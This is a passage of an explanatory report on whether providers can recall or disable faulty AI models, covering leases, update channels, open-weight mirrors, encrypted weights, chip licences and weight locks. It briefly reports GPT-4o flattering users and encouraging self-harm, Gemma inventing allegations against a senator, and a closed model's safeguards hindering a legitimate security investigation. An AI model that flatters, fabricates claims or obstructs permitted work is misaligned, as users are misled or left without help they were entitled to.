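Finally, the provider can keep a component that the assistant needs, such as the database of medicines, on its own server. Switching off the database disables every copy at once. However, the assistant cannot work without a connection, and the provider may see what each pharmacy looks up, which removes much of the reason for running the assistant locally.

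| Method | What a copy does when the network is down | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled credential | Local functions keep running; outside services are out of reach anyway | People who rely on faulty local answers |
| Blocklist | Keeps running on the last list it received | Patients, if the version is faulty |
| Licence lease | Runs until the lease expires, then stops | Patients before expiry if the version is faulty; the pharmacy afterwards |
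| Component on a server | Stops working at once | The pharmacy, even if nothing is wrong |

A designer has to choose between these risks before anyone knows which fault will occur. If a wrong answer could kill someone and the pharmacist can look up the dose in a book, stopping is the better default. For software that keeps a ventilator running, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing. A program can also stop only some functions, for example by switching off dose calculations when the lease expires but still showing the pharmacy's records. Leases and server components also leave users dependent on the provider. If it goes bankrupt and its servers close, every copy stops, including those that work perfectly. Whether a determined user can remove the check depends on encrypted weights and hardware locks.

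### How long a lease keeps a faulty copy running

Suppose the lease lasts seven days, the assistant renews it every day, and the provider stops granting renewals today. A connected copy last renewed within the past 24 hours, so it has between 6 and 7 days left. If the assistant instead renews only when the lease expires, a copy may have anywhere from 0 to 7 days left, with an average of 3.5 days if expiry times are spread evenly over the week.

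Copies that make contact more often run longer after the provider cuts them off, because frequent renewal keeps the lease nearly full. If the lease lasts L days and a copy renews it every r days, the copy runs for between L − r and L more days after being cut off, or L − r/2 on average.

The same sum gives how long a healthy copy can keep running during a network failure. With daily renewal, a pharmacy can lose its connection for 6 days without losing the assistant. If the copy renews only when the lease expires, a one-hour failure at that moment is enough to stop it. A provider that relies on the lease alone can't both stop faulty copies quickly and keep healthy ones running through long failures, because each day a healthy copy can run without a connection is also a day a faulty copy can keep running. A ship that spends three weeks at sea needs a lease of more than 21 days, and if the provider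 discovers the decimal fault just after the ship sails, the crew may get wrong doses for the whole voyage.

The provider can stop connected copies before the lease runs out by answering their daily request with a signed order to stop. Those copies will then stop within 24 hours. The lease is still needed for copies that never receive the order because they are at sea or the user has blocked the connection. A sensible design would therefore use stop orders for passive users and keep the lease as a backup, making it long enough to cover the longest outage an honest customer is likely to have.

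### When the channel does the damage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Airlines were still recovering the next day.

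CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a small mismatch. A set of detection rules was written for 21 input values, but the program on customers' computers supplied 20. Nobody noticed for months because all the earlier rules, and the ones used in tests, accepted anything in the 21st place. On 19 July a new rule had to check the actual 21st value, so the program tried to read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

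CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the update went out at 04:09 UTC and that the company reversed it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. In that time it reached 8.5 million machines. Computers that were offline throughout were unaffected, but the reversal did not repair those that had already crashed. GeekWire reported that the fix involved starting Windows in safe mode and deleting the file. About 99 per cent of the affected program's Windows installations were online again by 29 July.

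CrowdStrike tested new versions of its main program on its own staff, then on early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file bypassed these precautions because it belonged to a faster category of update, which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data rather than code. Even customers that had chosen to stay on an older version of the main program received the file. Providers of AI systems could easily make the same mistake, since model weights and filter rules are also data, and a small change to either can alter what the system does.

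Attackers can also take over an update channel. This happened to Notepad++, a free text editor popular with programmers, between June and 2 December 2025, according to a statement by its developer reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026). The attackers, probably a group backed by the Chinese state, broke into the company that hosted the project's website and redirected update requests from selected users to their own servers. They lost access to the hosting server in September but still had its internal passwords, which could have let them keep redirecting requests for another three months.

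The attack worked because the updater didn't properly check what it had downloaded. According to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*, the targets were telecommunications and financial firms in East Asia, and one researcher knew of three organisations where the intruders got in through Notepad++. Most users received the genuine update, so the developer could have tested his own copy every day and found nothing wrong. He has since added signature checks, but he advised users to download and install the new version by hand. Once users have reason to distrust an update channel, the provider needs another way to reach them.

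### Safeguards and their limits

A signature check would have stopped the fake Notepad++ updates, unless the attackers had also stolen the signing key. It would not have stopped CrowdStrike's file, because that file came from CrowdStrike itself.

The Update Framework recommends requiring several signatures on an update, so that a thief with one key can't issue one. It also advises limiting what keys kept online can authorize, and having a quick way to revoke and replace a key. A provider might require three of five employees to sign any order that disables the pharmacy assistant. This makes a theft or a rogue employee less dangerous, but it also means reaching three people for an urgent order, even in the middle of the night. If all five work for the same company, they may all follow the same mistaken instruction. An offline copy also can't receive notice that a stolen key has been revoked,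 and may accept orders signed with that key until it does.

CrowdStrike's main remedy was a staged rollout. It now sends new files of this kind to a small group of machines first and watches how those machines behave before sending the files to larger groups. If it had started with 1 per cent of the affected machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Staging delays the correction for everyone after the first group. If the pharmacy provider sends its repair to 100 pharmacies on Monday, 1,000 on Tuesday and the rest on Wednesday, then 8,900 pharmacies keep misreading commas for two extra days. Staging also works best for faults that show up quickly, and crashes are the easiest to notice. Suppose the repaired model has a new fault that affects one answer in 50,000. If each of the first 100 pharmacies asks 40 questions a day, they get 4,000 answers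 on Monday. The chance that any of those answers shows the fault is only about 8 per cent, and somebody would also have to recognise the answer as wrong.

Rollback has a similar weakness. CrowdStrike's reversal couldn't help computers that no longer started. A program can avoid this problem by keeping the old version on the disk and returning to it automatically after two failed starts. But a model that starts normally and then gives wrong doses won't trigger this rollback.

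CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when and where they install these files. A hospital can now try an update on a few office computers before it reaches the wards. This is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants corrections that don't depend on the user, because CrowdStrike responded to a failure on this scale by making its updates depend more on users. A provider could let customers postpone ordinary updates and reserve immediate installation for emergencies. But its most hurried updates would then go straight to every customer, and the CrowdStrike channel that failed in July 2024 was itself built for responding quickly to new threats.

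## Why published model weights cannot be called back

CrowdStrike could change files on 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes because its own program was running on all of them. A provider that publishes only model weights has no program on the user's machine. Only the program that loads the weights could check for a newer version. Somebody else usually wrote that program, and it works just as well offline.

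Suppose the provider of the pharmacy assistant had released it as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, instead of as a finished program. One pharmacy loads the weights in Ollama, another in software from its till supplier, and a third on a laptop that never goes online. All three copies misread decimal commas, and the provider has no connection to any of them.

Some older file formats can carry program code that runs when someone loads the model, so a provider could in theory put an update check there. But attackers can hide malware in the same place. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) studies this problem and recommends that insecure older options work only if users explicitly switch them on. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the weights and a description of how they are arranged, so converting an older file to one of these formats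 would remove the update check.

### From one file to many

Suppose the pharmacy model has 4 billion weights and its provider publishes it on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website for sharing and downloading models). The table shows what happens to the model next.

| Step | What happens to the model | What the provider can still find out |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A pharmacy copies the file | The number of downloads, but usually not who made them |
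| Mirror | A stranger uploads an identical copy under another account | Where the copy is, if it is public |
| Compression | A hobbyist rounds the numbers from 16 bits to 8, which shrinks the file from 8 GB to 4 GB | That the copy exists, if the hobbyist names the original |
| Derivative | A Danish company trains the model further on Danish medicine leaflets | The same, but only a test can show whether the fault is still there |
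| Product | A manufacturer builds the Danish model into its pharmacy tills | Often nothing |

Unless a provider makes users register, it does not know who they are once they download the weights. The number of downloads is also a poor guide to the number of users, because someone may copy one download to 500 computers, while a company's automated tests may download the same weights many times.

The provider can still recognise a public mirror by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents that is the same for identical files. Compressing the model changes nearly every byte, so the fingerprint no longer matches, but a model that misread commas before compression still misreads them in much the same way.

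At the next step, the provider also can no longer repair the model by repairing the original. If it publishes corrected weights, the Danish company has to repeat its own training on them or find another fix, and the till manufacturer then has to install the result. Toh and Jain emphasise that such derivatives have no path back to the developer, and that a safety test of the original doesn't carry over to them.

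Modified versions of existing models make up a large part of what people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that 21 per cent of downloads were of fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular purpose. Another 16 per cent were of models with additional general training, and 4 per cent were of compressed versions. The share made by outsiders must be smaller than the combined 41 per cent, because developers often publish fine-tuned versions of their own models.

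Deleting the original upload of a model also doesn't remove the copies other people have made. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) studied models whose makers had removed the safeguards. It found that each had been repackaged an average of 2.4 times, often by people who had no connection with the maker.

### A hosted model and a published one

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to reverse its release.

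OpenAI could have stopped offering gpt-oss-120b, which would have made the model harder to find. But as Casper and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably prevent people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

The lack of an update channel keeps a provider's mistakes, as well as its repairs, from reaching downloaded models automatically. People who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's service received a bad update without choosing it. If OpenAI published an equally bad version of gpt-oss-120b, it would reach only those who downloaded it, and they could go back to their old file without waiting for OpenAI.

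Bengio and colleagues reach the same conclusion about open-weight models in general. They add that removing a model from a hub still significantly hinders many casual misusers, though motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere.

### Three attempted withdrawals

Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 on a Monday in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. In a statement quoted by Android Authority, the developers said they had accidentally missed toxicity testing, a check for abusive or hateful output, because they were unfamiliar with the new release process. By then, 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

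The hosting company OctoAI had also put WizardLM-2 on its servers. It kept offering the model after Microsoft withdrew it, and ran its own toxicity tests. On 26 April, ten days after the developers' statement, the GitHub user ethanc8 published *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (2024), a list of places where people could still get the models. The user advised caution because they had not checked whether the copies were identical to the originals, and people had no easy way to check after the official copy was deleted.

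People who kept the model were within their rights. Microsoft had released it under the Apache licence, which lets people use and share it. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to show that a developer can't take such permission back, and proposes revocable licences as a remedy. People also had little reason to delete their copies, because Microsoft had reported that a test was missing, not that a test had found the model dangerous.

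In autumn 2025, Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, the company's website for trying out models, after Gemma invented allegations of sexual misconduct against the US senator Marsha Blackburn. Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* quotes Google as saying that AI Studio was for developers and that the company had never intended other people to ask Gemma factual questions there. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), although the OECD's incident record (2025) is titled *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator*.

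The weights were also still in circulation. On 19 November, nearly three weeks after Google's statement, Blackburn (2025) wrote to the company's chief executive that developers had already built them into hundreds of applications. She rejected Google's argument that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough, and demanded that Google shut its models down "until you can control them". Google could shut down a hosted model such as Gemini, but not the copies of Gemma on other people's computers.

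Blackburn's letter gives one side of a dispute, and her figure of 200 million people who had downloaded Gemma may be a count of downloads rather than people. But she is right that removing Gemma from AI Studio didn't contain it. The removal makes more sense as a way to keep Gemma from people who might take its answers for facts. Such people are likely to find it on a website for trying out models, and Google controlled that website completely.

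Microsoft released Mage-Flow, a family of image models, on Hugging Face on 22 July 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). The model later disappeared from Microsoft's page. A user called M-vdBerg offers an unmodified copy of one version, downloaded around 30 July, before the removal, on a page titled *Mage-Flow*. That page gives no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether the model had a fault.

M-vdBerg kept Microsoft's warning that the model is for research only, and published fingerprints of the files. These can show whether a later copy matches M-vdBerg's, but not whether M-vdBerg's matches Microsoft's. The field for the exact version still contains a placeholder, and Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of the copy. Comfy-Org, the group behind the image-generation program ComfyUI, also offers repackaged files. Its *Mage-Flow* includes an 8-bit version, which the original's fingerprint can't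 identify.

Microsoft published Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which allows people to redistribute it. Even so, M-vdBerg promises to remove the mirrored copy if a rights holder asks. A provider that knows where a mirror is may therefore get it taken down by asking, but this won't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### What the provider can still do

The provider of the pharmacy model can publish corrected weights in the same place as the faulty ones. Programs that fetch the newest version by default will download them the next time they check, unless the user has pinned the old version. The provider can also put a warning on the page and ask hubs and software suppliers to pass it on. A pharmacist who downloaded the file in March and has no reason to visit the page again won't see the warning.

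Delisting the faulty version stops new downloads from that page, so it achieves more the earlier the provider does it. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) describes a sharp rise in downloads after release, followed by a plateau as newer models attract attention. Withdrawing a model within hours may therefore prevent most of its downloads, but after six months most have already happened. Even a fast withdrawal did not make WizardLM-2 unavailable, because a few early downloaders were enough to keep it available to everyone else.

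The provider can remove the faulty weights but leave the page up, with an explanation and a link to the replacement. Deleting the whole page would be a mistake, because the provider would lose the most obvious place for a warning and users would lose the fingerprints they could use to check whether they had the faulty version.

A provider's removal request matters more at Hugging Face than at any other hub. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, calls the site the main destination for open models and counts over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 of them between November 2023 and March 2026. If Hugging Face removes a model and its public mirrors, an ordinary user may never find another copy.

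But Hugging Face decides what to remove, and its decisions can be hard to predict. In early October 2026 it took down a derivative whose maker advertised it for cyberattacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found similar models still on the site, some from the same maker. The company did not answer when he asked why it had removed only one. A provider that wants a hub to remove altered copies of its pharmacy model would also have to show that each copy contains the fault, because a fingerprint search won't find them.

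Some distributors intend to make removal impossible. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models as torrents, files that users' computers pass to one another in pieces. The site advertises that nobody can ever take its links down. This is exaggerated, since a torrent works only as long as people keep sharing the complete file, but a provider can't remove a torrent by asking a single company to take it down.

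**Hosting companies.** Many people use open-weight models on servers that belong to a hosting company. If 2,000 pharmacies send their questions to the same host, the host can replace a faulty model for all of them at once, as the original provider could if it ran the model itself. The provider needs only the host's cooperation, and the pharmacists don't have to do anything.

A host may have commercial reasons to refuse to switch off an old version of a model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, found heavy traffic to older versions alongside newer ones. In its sample, the older DeepSeek-V3 and R1 together received 32 per cent of requests to the most popular models, and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 received about 25 per cent. A likely reason is that customers have tested their own software with a particular version and don't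 want to repeat the work. Switching off the old version to correct a minor fault might break customers' software that was working well.

It is hard to establish what share of all use goes through hosts. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that people could use only about 6 per cent of them through the site's own interface, without hosting the models themselves. But the popular models may well be among that 6 per cent, so the figure doesn't show how much use goes through hosts. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with a hub or a host, so a provider can't work out what proportion of its users these companies could help it reach.

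### How slowly users change models

Even users who could easily install a new version often keep the old one. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) examined 323 open-source projects that use downloadable models. It compared each release with the next and found that developers had added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 comparisons, or 14 per cent. Developers changed ordinary software libraries three times as often.

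If every project had the same 14 per cent chance of changing a model at each release, about 54 per cent would go four releases without a change (0.856 × 0.856 × 0.856 × 0.856 ≈ 0.54). Some projects probably change models often and others hardly ever, which would make that share even higher. Developers also tended to keep the old model when they added a new one, so a change doesn't necessarily remove the old model.

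These figures don't show how developers would respond to an urgent warning. In most of the 2,814 cases there may have been no faulty model to replace, and developers usually made changes to add a feature. There is less evidence on security fixes, but it suggests a similar pattern. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports that after a version of Keras, a library for building and loading models, came out with critical security fixes, versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most of the newer ones. The study treats this as a hint, not proof.

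All these remedies apply after the weights are published. A provider has more control if it releases the model in stages, as Bengio and colleagues and Casper and colleagues both suggest. It might first host the pharmacy model for 50 pharmacies, then for 500, and publish the weights only when no serious fault has turned up for some months. Microsoft could have noticed during such a period that its toxicity test was missing. Staging can't catch a fault that appears only in rare cases, or one that only outsiders with the weights would discover. Developers are also trying to build locks into the weights.

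### The case for open release

Many of the benefits of open weights come from the same lack of control that prevents a recall. A provider that can't reach a copy also can't read what the user types, raise the price, impose a new version or end the service.

Hugging Face had reason to value this in July 2026, when AI agents attacked its systems with tens of thousands of automated actions. According to Fortune (2026), its security team first tried to investigate with a leading US company's model, but the model's safeguards hindered the work. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. According to a passage quoted from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this also meant that no data from the attack, and none of the credentials it referred to, left the company's systems.

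Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it is not a neutral source. The privacy benefit is still real, and it would be just as useful to a hospital that wants to analyse patients' records. The case doesn't settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender has to guard against all of them, and cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term.

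Researchers need models that stay the same so that they can repeat experiments. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 scientific papers that relied on closed language models from major providers. By June 2026, 71.6 per cent had used at least one model that its provider had since deprecated, or marked for retirement. For 34.3 per cent, a provider had already shut down at least one of the models used, so other researchers can no longer repeat that part of the work exactly. A research group that has stored an open-weight model can repeat its experiment for as long as it has a computer that runs the file, but it would lose that ability if the provider could disable every copy and did so.

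Users can also make repairs themselves. A pharmacy chain with its own programmers doesn't have to wait for the provider to fix the decimal commas. The same afternoon, it can add a rule that turns "2,5" into "2.5" before the text reaches the model. It might be able to do this with a hosted assistant too, but if the fault were in the weights, it could not retrain them without the provider's permission. Bengio and colleagues note that open release lets more people look for flaws and work on improvements, though this doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a particular flaw. As with the provider's repair, other pharmacies get the chain's repair only if they hear of it and install it.

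People can adapt open models to purposes that the original developer would never have paid for, such as a minority language or the note-taking habits of one medical specialty. Bengio and colleagues consider access to open models critical for organisations that could never afford to train a large model. Like Toh and Jain, they think the benefits may outweigh the extra risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous.

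### How much risk a release adds

Defenders of open release often argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. If a fraudster can choose among twenty similar models, recalling one would hardly inconvenience him. On this view, the inability to recall a model matters only if the model offers something people can't easily get elsewhere.

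OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b show how difficult it can be to judge the marginal risk of releasing a model's weights. On questions about practical biological knowledge with a potential for misuse, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's best closed models. Other open-weight models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well, which suggests that the release added little. But Zhang recounts that OpenAI's researchers concluded it could add new biological capabilities. People who agree on the scores can disagree about the marginal risk because they choose different baselines.

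Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk also accumulate across releases. If ten successive releases each raise a risk by 5 per cent over the previous level, the risk ends up 63 per cent higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Since nobody can withdraw the earlier models, each release permanently raises the baseline against which people judge the next.

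Marginal risk is a better guide to deliberate misuse than to accidents. A fraudster who can't get one harmful model will use another. But a pharmacist looking up a dose wants the correct one, and the existence of other faulty models doesn't make hers any less dangerous. Without the downloaded model, she might have used a hosted assistant, which its provider could have corrected overnight.

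## Technical locks that keep a local copy dependent on the provider

A provider can keep some control over copies on other people's computers by withholding something that every copy needs, such as a key, a part of the model or permission to use the chip. A user can get around a version check by deleting it from the program, but removing the request for a key doesn't help if the program still needs the key to run. The provider has to set up such a lock before release. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that protected hardware is no help once the weights are public, because people can then run them on any other machine.

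### Encrypted weights and attested keys

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to run the assistant on its own server so that patients' details stay in the building. The provider can deliver the weights as an encrypted file and release the key only to a computer that proves which software it is running. This proof, called attestation, is a report that the hardware itself produces and signs. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a guide from the chip maker, sets out the exchange in twelve steps. For the pharmacy chain, they come down to seven:

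1. Preparation. The provider signs the program that will run the model, encrypts the weights and sets the rules for releasing the key.
2. Registration. The companies involved register fingerprints of every approved component, from the chips' built-in software (firmware) to the program itself.
3. Start. The chain's server starts the program inside a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off part of the computer whose memory the chain's own administrators cannot read.
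4. Request. Software in the sealed-off part requests the key and receives a fresh random number.
5. Report. The hardware signs a report on the software, the main processor and the GPU, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic. The report includes the random number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
6. Check. A verification service compares the report with the registered fingerprints. The check fails if, for example, the firmware is unfamiliar or somebody has switched off a security feature.
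7. Release. If everything matches and the provider's rules still allow this version, the key server sends the key into the protected memory. The program decrypts the weights there and starts answering pharmacists.

To disable the faulty version 2.3, the provider sets the key server to stop releasing its key. Decryption then fails the next time the program starts, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*. But a copy that is already running has the weights in memory and might keep giving wrong doses for weeks if nobody restarts it. The provider can prevent this by writing a daily licence lease into the program. If the chain removed the lease, the program's fingerprint would change and it would never receive the key.

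The provider forces an update in much the same way. It encrypts the corrected weights under a new key, registers the new version and retires the old key, as NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* recommends. The provider still can't install version 2.4 on the chain's server, but once version 2.3 no longer starts, the chain must either install version 2.4 or go without an assistant.

The lock also gives the provider some control over how the chain maintains its own server. If a technician installs new firmware, the fingerprints change, and the key server withholds the key until somebody approves the new ones. The chain's staff can restart or replace the virtual machine in an emergency, but NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* makes clear that this does not bypass the key server. A chain that installs an urgent security patch on a Friday evening could be without its assistant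 until Monday.

Companies already sell models on these terms, mainly to protect the weights from theft. Buck reports in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that Google offers its Gemini models in preview on customers' own premises. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists a similar arrangement between Dell and SpaceXAI. A provider that has built a key server to prevent theft can also use it to recall models at little extra cost.

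### What the encryption costs

On suitable hardware, the protection barely slows a model down. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared models on the same machine with the protection on and off, changing nothing else. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5 per cent of its speed on four GPUs and about 3 per cent on eight. With badly configured software, the loss was 30 to 40 per cent, mostly because each small instruction to the GPU takes longer when the connection is encrypted. Training on eight GPUs became 10 to 13 per cent slower. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in low figures, but *From Models to Services* (2026) reports a similarly small loss on NVIDIA's older Hopper chips, below 7 per cent for most questions.

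Encrypting a model's weights makes the model slower to start. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an encrypted version of the safetensors file format and tests it on models of six sizes. In one widely used program, a model with 8 billion weights took 27 seconds to load instead of 1.7, and one with 32 billion took 112 seconds instead of 7.6. Once loaded, both ran at almost their normal speed. Most of the delay came from copying data in memory, which better programming could reduce. A pharmacy that starts its assistant once each morning would hardly notice the delay.

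The hardware may be a bigger obstacle. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that protected areas on ordinary processors are too slow for models with 70 billion weights, so the user needs more expensive GPUs with the protection built in. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, the company's design also requires every GPU in the machine to run in protected mode and doesn't support splitting one GPU between virtual machines. Unlike a large chain, a village pharmacy with one office computer can't plan for these requirements.

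Researchers are working on versions for phones and other small devices, whose protected areas are too small or slow to run a whole model. In *Amulet* (2025), the device downloads an encrypted model, and its protected area receives the key after attestation. The protected area disguises the weights and passes them to the ordinary processor, which does the heavy arithmetic. The protected area then turns the disguised result into a usable answer.

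All these designs need a connection whenever the program requests a key. A ship could get its key in port and keep the assistant running at sea, but a power cut would leave the crew without the assistant for the rest of the voyage.

### Where the encryption stops holding

Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the protection was secure. *From Models to Services* notes that researchers have long known of attacks that extract information indirectly from protected areas. Even without such an attack, the weights have to be readable somewhere for the chip to use them. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted in the GPU's memory too, but according to *CloakLM* (2026), current NVIDIA chips store them there unencrypted and rely on access control to keep others out. Zhu and colleagues' format uses only software. It protects a file copied without the key, but an authorised user's computer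 holds the decrypted weights in ordinary memory.

The lock has to hold on every machine, because one leaked set of decrypted weights can supply everybody who wants to avoid the key server. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 0.01 per cent chance per year (an invented figure) of leaking the weights through an attack or a mistake. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 63 per cent (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Most customers would never use a leaked copy, so the provider could still correct the model that a pharmacy chain runs, for example. But a fraudster who wanted an unfiltered model could keep using the leaked copy indefinitely.

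### Models with a part on the provider's server

A provider can keep an essential part of the model on its own server, much as it could with the database of medicines, instead of encrypting the whole model. The user's computer processes a question up to a certain point and sends the intermediate numbers to the provider. The provider sends back other numbers, which the user's computer turns into an answer. The provider can repair or switch off its own part without a key exchange.

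*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes Talaria, a system that divides a model in this way to keep customers' questions private. Its answers are identical, bit for bit, to those of the undivided model. The provider keeps all the learned weights, and a confidential virtual machine does the standard arithmetic that needs no weights, such as choosing the next word from a list of probabilities. What the customer controls is therefore closer to private access to a hosted model than to a local copy.

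A split model can be slow because its two parts must exchange numbers for every token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. Suppose one exchange takes 20 milliseconds and an answer has 200 tokens. One exchange per token adds 4 seconds to the answer. If the model has 36 layers and every layer needs an exchange, the delay grows to 144 seconds (0.02 × 36 × 200). The provider therefore has a reason to hold back one compact part and leave the rest with the user.

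But the smaller that part is, the easier it may be to do without. Developers often specialise a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the program adds to the model. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes keeping such adapters in a protected area under a lease. When the owner sends a signed order, the protected area erases the adapter and returns an attested report of the erasure. This recall is unusually complete because the owner gets evidence that no usable copy remains there. However, *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out that a model still works without its adapter. If the pharmacy provider withdrew an adapter with medical knowledge, the general model would keep answering questions about doses, probably less accurately than before.

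De Gregorio suggests splitting models by risk. Most of the weights would be open, but the developer would lock certain layers or let only approved users access functions that help with cyberattacks. He calls such tiered access technically challenging. A model that can find security holes to repair them can usually also find them for an attacker, so it is unclear which layers the developer would lock.

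Encrypted weights and split models rule out open release as people usually understand it. Anyone may be able to download the encrypted file, but nobody can run it without the provider's permission. The user of a split model never has the whole model. NVIDIA lists confidential computing as an alternative to open weights. The pharmacy chain would keep the privacy of local deployment but lose the freedom to retrain the model or preserve an old version.

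### Chips that need an operating licence

A lock in the chip controls the machine that runs the model and leaves the weights open. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that work as temporary passwords. Each password unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows down until its owner obtains another. According to Axios, the think tank Center for a New American Security proposed operating licences for AI chips in 2024.

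*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a possible design for such a chip. Thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, sit among the circuits that do the computing. Each block generates a random number, which the chip's owner forwards to a licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number and sends it back. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing a simple task the chip needs, such as routing data. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits around them.

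The blocks would take up little of the chip. Petrie estimates that each would need 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100. But the design is still a proposal, and only future chips could include it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it may be possible to add licences to existing chips through a firmware update. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that licences built into the hardware will be more robust but take longer to arrive.

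A licence can last for days, so a chip can keep working through a short network failure. However, in Petrie's design the chip's allowance is zero whenever it powers on, so it needs a new licence before it can run. If a storm cut off a hospital's electricity and internet, and the power returned first, the hospital's AI chips would not work until the internet was back, even if their old licences had another week left.

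A chip licence is a crude way to correct a faulty model, because an expired licence stops everything that runs on the chip. The same chip might run the pharmacy assistant in the morning and the chain's sales forecasts in the afternoon. An authority could make renewal depend on what the chip has been running, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists reports on a chip's activity as a possible condition. The authority would then need attestation again to make sure the reports were trustworthy. It would probably not be the model's provider. Petrie suggests national regulators or the parties to an international agreement, so the provider would have to persuade one of them that the assistant's misreading of commas justifies stopping a chip.

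In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that if chips can enforce safeguards, developers can distribute weights widely, including to countries that cannot afford to train their own models. In his view, restricting the weights without offering such an alternative would push people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. This is a serious argument for preferring chip controls to encrypted weights, but it applies best to models that need large machines. Gomes also observes that people run compressed models on consumer hardware. The 4-billion-weight pharmacy model fits on a laptop, so a user whose licensed chip stopped working could move the file there. Even for the largest models, Axios reports, the think tank expects that countries would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips contain the lock.

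Petrie aims to stop unauthorised use of at least 10,000 chips by an organisation that might spend a billion dollars unlocking them. A government that helped design or make the chips would be harder to stop. The design also depends on checking that every route through the chip passes through several security blocks, and on nobody stealing the authority's signing keys.

### Locks in the weights themselves

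A developer can also try to make the weights useless to anyone without a key, with no special hardware. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* presents a method called AdaLoc, which removes the small group of weights that matter most to the model's performance and uses them as the key. Without them the model gives useless answers, and adding them back restores full accuracy. Authorised repairs change only the weights in the key, so the provider could correct the pharmacy assistant by sending out a small new key without replacing the large file.

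Because the large file never changes, a pharmacist who keeps the old key can still run the old version after a recall, and it will still misread commas. The paper leaves replacing and cancelling keys to future work, along with attacks by people who know how the method chooses its weights. The user's computer could hold the key in a protected area, which would need far less protected memory than a whole model. The provider could then refuse to renew the key, but would again depend on the hardware and the key server.

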